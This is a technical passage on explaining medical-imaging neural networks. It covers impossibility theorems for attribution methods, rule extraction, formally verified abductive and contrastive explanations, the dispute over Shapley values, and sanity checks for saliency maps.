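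Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. On radiographs, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For their 121-layer network, the Grad-CAM and SHAP scores correlated fairly well with each other (0.66 to 0.79), but the LIME scores correlated much less with either (0.06 to 0.45).

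Sarpong and Commey argue that "which method is correct?" is usually a badly posed question, because the methods define importance differently. They want researchers to report the baseline, the path and the other choices along with the map, and offer a ten-item checklist for this. A completed checklist would help a technical reader, but a doctor would still need to know what to conclude from a red patch.

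### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a doctor sees a large positive attribution on a patch of lung and concludes that the score would rise if the patch became more opaque. Anyone with access to the network can check this conclusion. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that for a large family of methods, such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

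The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score on the baseline:

$$\sum_{i}\phi_i(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,[f(X')]$$

where $X'$ is drawn from the baseline images (or is a single fixed image). A linear method treats a sum of models as the sum of its parts. The theorem needs this for models in which each feature makes a separate contribution, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$. The attribution of feature $i$ must then be the one the method would give for $f_i$ alone, and by completeness that is $f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\,[f_i(X'_i)]$. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

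Now consider any rule that looks at the attributions and answers yes or no to a question about how the network behaves near $x$. Like a medical test, the rule has a sensitivity (for questions where yes is right) and a specificity (where no is right), with networks in place of patients. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the network in the class on which the rule does worst. The theorem is that

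$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A rule that ignores the attributions and returns "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which already reaches this limit for rules based on the attributions.

Three small networks show why. Each takes one number $x$, the opacity of a patch. The patient's patch has $x=1$, and the baseline is a clear patch with $x=0$. All three networks score the clear patch 0 and the patient's patch 1.

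- The first network's score climbs to 1 at $x=0.5$ and stays level from there on.
- The second network's score stays at 0 until $x=0.5$, then climbs and is still climbing at $x=1$.
- The third network's score climbs to 2 at $x=0.5$, then falls and is still falling at $x=1$.

Every complete method gives the opacity an attribution of $1-0=1$ for all three scores. But if the patch became slightly more opaque, the first score would stay the same, the second would rise and the third would fall.

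Suppose a rule predicts whether the score would rise, and it outputs yes with probability $p$ when the attribution is 1. The correct answer is yes for the second network and no for the third, so the rule's sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity is at most $1-p$. Their sum therefore cannot exceed 1.

The general proof works the same way. It starts with two networks that behave differently near $x$. Because of linearity, it can change one feature's contribution at a time without affecting the attributions of the others. It changes each contribution far from $x$, where the baseline lies, until the average over the baseline takes the value needed to make the two networks' attributions identical. The networks still behave differently near $x$.

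This requires a class of models that includes the altered networks, and a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood. The first condition is mild because functions made of a few straight segments are enough, as in the example, and neural networks can easily produce them.

The theorem limits how much anyone can infer about the network's behaviour from the attributions. People sometimes misreport it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, summarizes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

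### An attribution with the wrong sign

Smooth, simple functions cause trouble too, not just the networks in the proof, which may look contrived. Suppose the score is $f(x)=x^2-x$ and the patient has $x=1$, where the score is 0. The slope there is $2x-1=1$, so a slight increase in $x$ raises the score.

The baseline is $+\sqrt{0.75}$ or $-\sqrt{0.75}$ (about 0.87 or −0.87) with equal chance. The square is 0.75 either way and the two values of $x$ average to zero, so the average baseline score is 0.75. The attribution is $0-0.75=-0.75$. More of this feature raises the score, so a reader who took the minus sign to mean the opposite would be wrong.

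The attribution would have been about +0.12 against the positive baseline alone and about −1.62 against the negative one. Because there is only one feature, completeness alone determines each value, so the difference doesn't come from how a particular method divides credit among features.

A theorem in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) helps explain what went wrong. It applies to methods that are complete and linear and that give zero to any feature with no effect on the output. For a smooth model, the attributions of every such method equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a correction that depends on the model's curvature. In the example with the negative baseline, the first part is $1\times1.87$, which has the right sign, but the correction of −3.48 makes the total negative.

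If the model is linear, the correction is zero and all these methods agree. The more sharply the model can curve, the larger the correction can be. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual requirements are too restrictive, and they build a framework that keeps only the linearity requirement. The theorem does not apply to a method that drops completeness, but that alone does not show that the method's attributions are a good guide to the network's behaviour.

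### What happened on real data

The theorem guarantees only that any given rule fails on some networks, and a rule might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with networks trained on tabular data and on images. They used attributions to answer questions such as whether changing a feature would move the output in a desired direction, or whether a network relied on a feature it should have ignored. They then checked the answers against what the networks did.

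Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little or no better than guessing, which is good evidence that the problem is not confined to artificial functions. This result does not give an error rate for chest X-ray networks, because that rate would depend on the network, the baseline and the question.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer, because it is by definition the rate of change over a vanishingly small step. In the example with $x^2-x$, the gradient of +1 correctly shows that the score rises.

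It is hard to know how small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect. The function $f(x)=x-0.01\sin(200x)$ is almost a straight line with a fine ripple. Its slope at $x=0$ is −1, yet any step to the right longer than 0.01 raises the score. If the ripple is too fine to notice in the data, someone relying on this gradient would predict the wrong direction for every change that matters.

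The theorem also depends on how little the reader knows about the model. Someone who knew that the network was linear could reconstruct its behaviour from a few attributions. This leaves open how simple a model has to be before an explanation helps.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; latest revision November 2026) defines an informative explanation by comparing two sets of models. The first contains all the models in some class that give the patient the same score. The second contains only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some samples of other inputs, the second set can produce fewer combinations of outputs than the first. Otherwise, the explanation adds nothing to the score.

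Whether a gradient is informative depends on how fast the slope can change. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even if their steepness is limited. One can always bend such a function in a tiny region around the patient's input to give it any permitted slope there, without changing its output on the other inputs in the sample.

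The gradient becomes informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope changes. In the $x^2-x$ example, the slope at the patient is 1 and changes at a rate of 2, so it must stay positive for a distance of at least $1/2$ in either direction. It reaches zero at $x=0.5$. A gradient with a limit like this supports a definite conclusion over a definite range, but heat maps do not normally include such a limit.

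SHAP follows a similar pattern for decision trees, models that reach an output through a series of threshold questions. SHAP values are informative when the number of questions in a row has a fixed maximum, but not otherwise. This is because a patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the patient. A deep enough tree can keep these fixed while giving any outputs on a sample of other inputs.

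The definition is easy to meet, because an explanation counts as informative if it restricts the model's behaviour in even a tiny region around the patient. The negative results are therefore strong, but the positive ones are weak, since an informative explanation may still be useless in practice. Günther and colleagues limit their claims to tabular data. They mention that networks trained to resist small disturbances tend to have more readable gradients on images, which fits the theory, but they leave images to later work.

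### Repairs and a further limit

An obvious remedy is to add the missing information to the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) applies this remedy to the example of a doctor using a model that predicts chronic heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a plot across patients shows SHAP values rising with age. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if the patient were older.

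That does not follow. In one of their examples, the plotted SHAP values rise with age, but the predicted risk falls if the patient's age increases and nothing else changes. SHAP values for other features can also depend on age, and the plot for age does not show this. For instance, the model might treat chest pain during exercise as a warning sign only at certain ages.

The "explanation card" proposed by Günther and colleagues keeps the SHAP plot and adds direct tests. For the 50 most similar patients, software varies the age, leaves everything else unchanged and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the range of results. The doctor can use the plot in regions where the range around it is narrow, but should not where it is wide. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values become informative, in their sense of the word, when they come with a tight enough guarantee of stability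 in a neighbourhood.

SHAP works best for an additive model, in which each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. The plot for age then shows exactly how the prediction changes with age. The cards can show whether a model is roughly additive near a patient. If each SHAP value has a variance of at most $\varepsilon$ once its own feature is fixed, an additive model fits the original with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features.

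With ten clinical measurements, $d^2$ is 100. For a radiograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 2.5 billion, so the guarantee would be worthless unless $\varepsilon$ were extraordinarily small. Grouping pixels into a few dozen patches would reduce the factor, but someone would have to justify the grouping. Günther and colleagues designed the cards for tables of patient data, and equally readable cards may not be possible for images.

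Retraining causes a separate problem. Caraker and colleagues prove that when some features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by their overall importance can be faithful to each model, stable across training runs and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely mostly on the first and another on the second. A faithful ranking must then change between the runs, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to rank the two features as tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. The proof is only a few lines long, and they checked it in Lean, a computer proof system.

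Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging importance over at least 25 trained models and accepting ties between features that the average cannot separate. The average gives a stable account of what such models tend to use, but it is less helpful to a doctor with one flag from one network, because it may not describe that network. Their theorem covers overall rankings, not the map for a single image, but it is reasonable to expect similar instability there because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

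### Asking the network directly

Based on their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. They proved that this can answer a well-defined question, and found that it can outperform more complex attribution methods.

Someone who suspects that the text marker on a portable image caused a flag can cover the marker, run the radiograph through the network again and see whether the score falls below the threshold. This test needs one extra prediction and no heat map. The result applies only to the replacement used, so it is sensible to try several, such as a plain background, a blurred patch and a marker from another machine.

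Testing a range of changes takes more runs. Suppose an engineer defines a range of moderate brightness changes to a patch and wants to know whether they would remove the flag. If at least 10% of the changes in that range would remove it, 29 random trials have at least a 95% chance of finding one. If none of the 29 removes the flag, the engineer has good evidence that fewer than 10% of the changes would.

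This test requires someone to suspect the marker first, and a heat map may prompt that suspicion. Random trials can also miss a rare change that removes the flag, however many the engineer runs, so ruling out every such change requires a proof.

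## Rules extracted from networks and explanations with a proof

A claim about every altered version of a radiograph has to be stated as a rule. A rule extracted from a surrogate model can look identical to one proved from the network's own arithmetic, but only the proved rule is guaranteed to hold for the network.

### Trees that imitate a network

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s, is an early example of rule extraction. It builds a decision tree from a trained network's outputs instead of the correct labels. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data because every question in the tree splits the cases into smaller groups. TREPAN generates artificial cases for the small groups and labels them with the network's outputs. A limit on the tree's size keeps it readable.

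The usual score for such a tree is its fidelity, which here means the share of cases on which the tree and the network give the same output. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a good imitation should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

High fidelity can be easy to get. If a network flags 5 radiographs in 100, the rule "never flag" agrees with it on the other 95, which gives a fidelity of 95%. Reporting agreement separately for flagged and unflagged images would show that the rule misses every flagged one, but correlated features cause a problem that is harder to detect.

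Suppose a network flags every radiograph with a portable-scanner marker and ignores everything else. Among 1,000 radiographs, 100 have the marker, and 90 of those also show an opacity. Another 20 show an opacity but have no marker. The rule "opacity, therefore flag" misses 10 of the radiographs the network flags and flags 20 that the network does not, so its fidelity is 97%. The rule also seems medically sound, even though the network does not respond to opacities. At a hospital whose portable scanners print no marker, the network would flag no radiographs, but the rule would still flag those with opacities.

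Artificial cases can help here if some of them have a marker without an opacity. But even perfect agreement between the rule and the network would only show that their outputs match. One program can multiply two numbers by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a table, and comparing their answers won't reveal the difference. A rule that matched the network on every possible input would correctly state which radiographs the network flags, but it would not describe the steps the network takes.

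Some researchers have computed formal explanations on surrogate models that imitate the original one. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that a guarantee proved for the surrogate need not hold for the original model.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A model small enough to check by hand can show what a proof about the original model would look like. This one has three yes-or-no features: a scanner marker, an opacity, and an effusion (fluid around the lung). It flags pneumonia if the marker is present, or if the opacity and the effusion are both present. The patient's radiograph shows all three, so the model flags it.

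An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the output and contains nothing superfluous. Write $v$ for the patient's values, $x$ for any other possible values, and $\kappa$ for the model's output. A set $S$ guarantees the output if

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i\in S}x_i=v_i\Bigr)\rightarrow\kappa(x)=\kappa(v)$$

A set of features $S$ is an abductive explanation if every case that matches the patient on those features gets the same output as the patient, and this stops being true if any one feature is removed from $S$.

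| Features held at "present" | Can the flag disappear? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Opacity | Yes, if the marker and the effusion are absent |
| Effusion | Yes, if the marker and the opacity are absent |
| Marker | No |
| Opacity and effusion | No |

The abductive explanations are therefore {marker} and {opacity, effusion}. Both are "smallest" in the sense that removing any feature would stop them from being explanations, even though the second has more features. Each also gives a valid rule about the model, such as "if the marker is present, the model flags the radiograph".

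A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change can alter the output while everything else stays the same. For a set $C$, the condition is

$$\exists x:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i\notin C}x_i=v_i\Bigr)\wedge\kappa(x)\neq\kappa(v)$$

and again no feature may be superfluous. Removing the marker alone leaves the flag in place, because the opacity and the effusion still trigger it. Removing the opacity alone also leaves it in place. The flag disappears if both go, or if the marker and the effusion both go, so the contrastive explanations are {marker, opacity} and {marker, effusion}.

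So covering the marker and running the image again can mislead an engineer. The model would still flag the image, and the engineer might conclude that the marker played no part, even though the marker alone would have been enough to produce the flag. Tests that change one thing at a time miss this whenever the model has two separate routes to the same output.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes abductive explanations as answers to "why this prediction?" and contrastive explanations as answers to "why not another?". Every abductive explanation must share a feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, changing the contrastive features could alter the output while the abductive features stayed fixed, which is impossible because fixing the abductive features guarantees the output. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that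 overlap every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. A program that has found all explanations of one kind can therefore work out the other kind without querying the model again.

### Finding an explanation by deletion

With three features, a person can check every set. With 784 pixels there are far too many sets, so programs use a shortcut. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, set out the standard version:

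1. Start with every feature fixed at the patient's value. This set trivially guarantees the output.
2. Release one feature, so that it can take any value in the allowed range.
3. Ask a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, whether the features that are still fixed guarantee the output.
4. If they do, leave the feature released. If they do not, fix it again and keep it in the explanation.
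5. Go on to the next feature until each has had one turn.

One pass is enough, because if the guarantee fails without a feature while many others are fixed, it will also fail later, when fewer are fixed.

Suppose the program tests the marker first in the toy model. The opacity and the effusion still guarantee the flag, so the program drops the marker. If it also dropped the opacity, only the effusion would remain fixed, and the model doesn't flag a case with an effusion alone, so the program keeps the opacity. It keeps the effusion for the same reason and returns {opacity, effusion}.

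Now suppose the program tests the opacity first, then the effusion, then the marker. It drops the opacity because the marker and the effusion together guarantee the flag. It then drops the effusion because the marker alone guarantees the flag. It keeps the marker because the flag isn't guaranteed with nothing fixed, and it returns {marker}.

Both runs explain the same model's decision about the same patient, and both answers are proved. Of the six possible testing orders, the two that begin with the marker return {opacity, effusion}, which would reassure a radiologist. The other four return {marker}, which would alarm the same radiologist. A vendor who wanted a respectable explanation would only have to test the marker first, and the result would still pass a proof checker.

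People usually choose the order for innocent reasons, such as speed or a smaller explanation. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence on order among the weaknesses of existing methods. Computing every abductive explanation would remove the arbitrariness, but there can be very many. If a model with 20 yes-or-no features flags anyone who has at least 10 of them, a patient with all 20 has 184,756 abductive explanations, one for each choice of 10.

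A safeguard that takes less work is to test the suspicious feature directly. One query can establish whether the marker alone guarantees the flag, and another can establish whether the model can ever flag a radiograph without it. This again requires someone to suspect the marker, but the answer no longer depends on the order.

### How a verifier proves that a set is enough

The deletion algorithm relies on the verifier in step 3. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this step with a small network that has three inputs and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network's scores are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so it predicts class 2. The verifier checks whether keeping the second and third inputs at 1 guarantees class 2 when the first can take any value from 0 to 1.

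The verifier sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers, so one calculation covers infinitely many values of the first input. One hidden unit multiplies the inputs by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results. Its lowest possible value is $0\cdot2+1\cdot2+1\cdot1=3$, and its highest is $1\cdot2+1\cdot2+1\cdot1=5$. After the same calculation for the other units, the score for class 1 must lie between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. The score for class 2 is therefore always higher, which proves that the second and third inputs are sufficient.

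In larger networks the ranges tend to become too wide, because the calculation lets each unit reach its extreme independently of the others, even though no single input may push two units to their extremes together. If the final ranges overlap, the verifier has neither proved nor disproved the claim.

The verifier can then split the problem into cases. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and pass a positive input through unchanged. The verifier considers a unit's "off" and "on" cases separately and gets tighter ranges for each. With 20 undecided units there can be over a million combinations, and each further unit doubles the number, so programs stop after a time limit.

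Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by merging units that behave alike. Like TREPAN's tree, the smaller network is a simplified stand-in, but the method tracks every error the merging introduces, so the network outputs ranges wide enough to include whatever the original would have produced. A set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore provably sufficient for the original. A set that fails on the smaller network might still be sufficient for the original, so the method restores some of the units and tries again.

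### The dispute over Shapley values

Because abductive explanations have an exact definition, researchers can use them to check heat maps and other attributions. One such attribution method, SHAP, averages a feature's effect on the score over every order in which features can be added. Since 2023, Marques-Silva, Huang and their colleagues have used abductive explanations to argue that SHAP can mislead people about which features matter.

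A feature counts as relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Because of the overlap between the two kinds of explanation, an irrelevant feature appears in no contrastive explanation either, so it is never needed to guarantee the output or to change it.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features:

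| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the case to explain, both features equal 1 and the output is 1. Feature 2 makes no difference as long as feature 1 keeps its value, so the only abductive explanation is {feature 1}.

SHAP uses the average output for each set of known features, with all combinations of the others equally likely. The average is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 if only feature 1 is known, 1.25 if only feature 2 is known, and 1 if both are. Adding feature 1 first raises the average by 0.25, and adding it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its SHAP value, the mean of the two changes, is 0. Adding feature 2 first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is 0.25. SHAP therefore assigns all the importance to feature 2, although feature 1 alone determines the output.

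Two-feature models prove that this can happen. To find out how often it does, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of these functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. The rate for individual decisions was lower. Counted by input, the problem occurred in about 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in under 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for functions with any number of variables.

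Because critics could call the functions behind these results artificial, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also examines a published decision tree for meningococcal disease, a dangerous bacterial infection. The tree uses nine patient features, including age, vomiting, the type of area where the patient lives, and petechiae, which are pinpoint bleeding spots in the skin. In 151 (19.7%) of the 768 possible combinations of these features' values, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one.

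One of them is a patient over 5 from a rural area who has neither petechiae nor vomiting. The tree's output has two abductive explanations, {age, area} and {age, vomiting}. Petechiae are in neither, so their absence is irrelevant to the output, yet it has a SHAP value of −0.143, while the area and the absence of vomiting each have 0.045. A doctor reading these numbers would think that the absence of petechiae counted about three times as much as the area or the absence of vomiting.

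Another objection is that relevance and Shapley values are different quantities, so a conflict between them refutes neither. Huang and Marques-Silva report this objection and answer that they cannot see any meaning for the values that would not mislead people. They add that irrelevant features are also never needed in the smallest changes that alter a prediction. They also quote an influential early paper on Shapley explanations, according to which a feature with "no influence" on the prediction would get a contribution of 0.

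Still, the objection has some force. In the two-feature example, learning feature 2 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 if feature 1 is unknown, and SHAP correctly reports an average that includes this situation. But in the case to be explained, feature 1 is known and decides the output, so an average that includes situations where it is unknown is of little use to someone asking what determined this particular output. The critique therefore succeeds against a common reading of SHAP values, that they show what determined a particular output, but they still correctly describe how averages change.

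*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a database theory paper from outside the group, interprets the result in much the same way. It considers a similar problem, how to divide responsibility for a query's answer among the facts in the database, and argues that facts that appear in no minimal support for the answer should get zero. It notes that SHAP fails the equivalent condition for classifiers.

In one defence quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, SHAP's supporters also appeal to practice. They acknowledge its limitations but cite its "demonstrated effectiveness", discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. That is true of the citations, but a discovery confirmed by later experiments would be better evidence. It would show that SHAP can suggest good hypotheses, but not that a given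 set of values correctly explains a given output.

The critics want to keep Shapley's method of division. *The Explanation Game* (2025) stresses that the values depend on the chosen payoff, and that SHAP's payoff is only one option. Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output with a simpler payoff, which is 1 if a set of features guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. With this payoff, irrelevant features always get a value of zero.

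In the toy pneumonia model, such scores rank the features, which the two abductive explanations alone do not do. With the new payoff, the marker gets 2/3 and the opacity and the effusion get 1/6 each, because the marker completes a sufficient set in four of the six orders. Ordinary SHAP gives the same ranking here, with 0.21 for the marker and 0.08 for each of the other two, so the two methods can conflict but don't have to.

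Létoffé and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score on trained models, measuring how well the top five features matched on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers but 0.00 for a network that reads handwritten digits, which is more mixed than their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation. For complex models such as the digit network, their program uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a set of features is sufficient, so those scores are not backed by a proof about the whole model.

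### How far proofs reach

Proofs are already fast to compute on small tables of medical data. Labbaf and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to classify heart attack risk from 13 measurements. Abductive explanations took 0.08 seconds on average to compute and kept about eight of the 13 measurements fixed.

That guarantee is rather narrow, because a patient with a slightly different cholesterol level no longer matches the rule. Labbaf and colleagues therefore compute "space explanations", which can cover whole regions and relationships, such as a combination of age and cholesterol. These are more general but harder to read. A typical formula for the heart network had 51 inequalities. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, one version averaged more than 67,000, and a rule that long, even with a proof, is no more useful to a doctor than the network's weights.

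*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) applies the deletion method to a small diagnostic network trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data. The network's nine inputs describe cells from a breast lump. In the paper's example, the patient's values lie between 0.2 and 1, and each released input may move by up to 0.6 from the patient's value.

The verifier proves that inputs 1 to 5 can all vary together without changing the output. When input 6 varies as well, it finds a combination that changes the output, so input 6 stays in the explanation. The verifier runs out of time on input 7, which also stays because the standard method keeps any undecided input to be safe. It then proves that input 8 can vary along with the first five, but runs out of time again on input 9. The final explanation is {6, 7, 9}, but inputs 7 and 9 may be unnecessary because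 the verifier found a counterexample only for input 6.

De Palma and colleagues propose to label undecided inputs as unknown and let them go on varying. In the example, input 7 becomes unknown, and with it free to vary, the verifier finds counterexamples for inputs 8 and 9. The new explanation consists of inputs 6, 8 and 9, plus 7 as a less certain member. Input 8 has moved from "makes no difference" to "can change the output", although the network and the patient are the same. A complete verifier with enough time would settle every query on a network as small as the one in this illustration, but on large networks it is normal to run out of time.

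The larger tests used networks that classify small images. The times below are averages per image for 784-pixel handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range.

| Network | ReLU units | Standard explanation | With unknowns labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 24,600 | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 7 layers | 230,000 | 4 hours | 74 minutes |

The standard explanations for the seven-layer network contained an average of 452 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier had not found a counterexample for any of them. With the new labels, the explanations were about the same size, but the verifier had found a counterexample for 207 of the pixels, and 249 remained unknown. These averages cover only three images. On small colour photographs, computing an explanation took seven hours per image with the standard version and almost two with the new one.

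Boumazouza and colleagues tested a more modern design, a residual network (ResNet) with two residual blocks, on colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. Their own method, FAME, uses quick but loose range calculations and releases pixels in batches. A single round released only five or six pixels. Repeated rounds, each using the restrictions from the one before, released 476 on average and took 32 minutes.

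They report a lower average of 241 released pixels for the full procedure, which includes the final checks. This is hard to reconcile with the other figure, since extra steps should only release more pixels, but the two averages may cover different sets of images. Either way, more than half the picture stayed in the explanation. The allowed change in brightness was also tiny, only 2 steps on a scale of 255.

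De Palma and colleagues explain that the difficulty depends mainly on the number of units that act non-linearly. A chest X-ray network has far more of these than the seven-layer network, although it has fewer weights, about 7 million against 17 million. In the standard 121-layer design, the first layer alone produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 values, or about 800,000 units. All the layers together have roughly 15.7 million, 68 times as many as the seven-layer network.

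The image is also larger, since a radiograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features to test. If every query ran into the 60-second limit that De Palma and colleagues used for their larger networks, the standard method would take 35 days and return the entire radiograph as the explanation. Testing patches instead of pixels would reduce the number of queries but would not make each one easier. The larger networks in these studies had also been trained to resist small disturbances, which makes proofs easier. A hospital's network may not have been trained this way.

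Progress has been quick. On small networks, De Palma and colleagues computed standard explanations up to 16 times faster than earlier methods did. But none of these studies came close to computing an exact abductive explanation for a full-size chest X-ray network.

### From a proved rule to a medical reason

Even a much faster verifier would prove statements about the model, and only within the range someone chose. For the ResNet, that range was a change of at most 2 steps in 255 per pixel. A proof that some pixels are sufficient when the others stay within that range does not cover a radiograph whose marker someone has blacked out, because that change is far larger.

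A proof that covers a wide enough range of inputs can be very informative. If {marker} is an abductive explanation in the toy model, then the model flags every patient with the marker, whatever their lungs look like. Neither a heat map of one radiograph nor any number of test images could establish that. A hospital that received this proof would have good reason to reject the model.

Rejecting it would still require medical knowledge that is not in the proof. The formulas for {marker} and {opacity, effusion} have the same form, and the verifier checks them in the same way. People prefer the second because they know that pneumonia can cause opacities and effusions, and that a scanner's label is not a sign of disease.

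The choice is less obvious for the meningococcal tree. It has been proved that if a patient is over 5 and lives in a rural area, the tree gives the same output whether or not the patient has petechiae, a stiff neck or a coma. Considering where someone lives could be reasonable if the disease is more common in some areas, but the rule could also be an accident of which patients the tree's developers had data on. We can only tell which from evidence about patients, just as Swartout's group had to consult the medical literature to find out what was wrong with the number 0.67.

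The toy model has features called "opacity" and "effusion", but a proved explanation of a real network that reads images is a list of pixels. Such a list is as ambiguous as a heat map about what the network responded to in those pixels. Some designs, such as prototype networks, build comparisons with example images into the model, but for an ordinary network the proof does not cover the step from pixels to a medical term.

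An explanation that a doctor would accept can also give false reassurance. In the toy model, an opacity and an effusion together guarantee a flag, but the model would also flag a patient with healthy lungs and a marker. A doctor who received only {opacity, effusion} would have a correct, proved and medically sensible explanation of this flag, but would not be warned about that error.

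## Controlled tests of whether a heat map depends on the model

Researchers cannot check a heat map directly because they have no independent record of what the network used in a given radiograph. They test the map by changing the network or the image in a known way, working out what a faithful map should then show, and checking whether the map shows it. If a map stays the same after they destroy everything the network has learned, it was probably not showing what the network had learned.

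Most of these tests can show that a heat map is faulty if it stays the same when the model changes, but a heat map that does change may still be wrong about what influenced the model's decision.

### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test. It compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. An edge detector uses no network and no training, yet its output closely resembled some kinds of heat map, and its lines often fell on the object the network had identified.

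To test a method, the researchers computed its heat map for an image, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. They computed a new map after each replacement. By the end, the network had lost everything it learned in training, so the last map should have looked quite different from the first.

A second test shuffled the labels instead of altering the weights. The team trained a new network on the shuffled labels until it matched more than 95% of them, which it could do only by memorizing the images. On new images it did no better than guessing. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to those labels.

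The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. The Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed, no matter how much of the network the team filled with random weights. This method computes a gradient map but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, which makes the map sharper and more attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

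A bird was still recognizable in the Integrated Gradients map after the team had randomized several blocks of layers. But when they ranked the pixels by attribution, keeping the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began.

This happens because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel zero, whatever the weights are. Suppose a linear network has weights of 2, −1 and 3 for three white pixels in a handwritten digit. If each pixel has a brightness of 1, the attributions are also 2, −1 and 3. Random weights of −1, 2 and −3 would reverse every sign, but a map of the absolute values would still show the same digit on an empty background.

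### Criticism of the randomization test

A heat map can look similar before and after randomization even when the method is faithful to the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Even an untrained network may respond more to the strokes than to the background, so faithful maps of a trained and an untrained network could both show the digit.

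Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the maps from a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the untrained network's maps highlighted both photographs. Even Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed on this task. Yona and Greenfeld still think a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but they worry that a careful version of the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

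Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is how the test compares maps. It often uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two patterns of random noise have an SSIM near 0, so a method that ignored both the network and the image and returned new random noise each time would get an excellent score. The test therefore favours noisy methods, such as the plain gradient.

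The other problem is that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some networks also have connections that let signals bypass a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its class scores often remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

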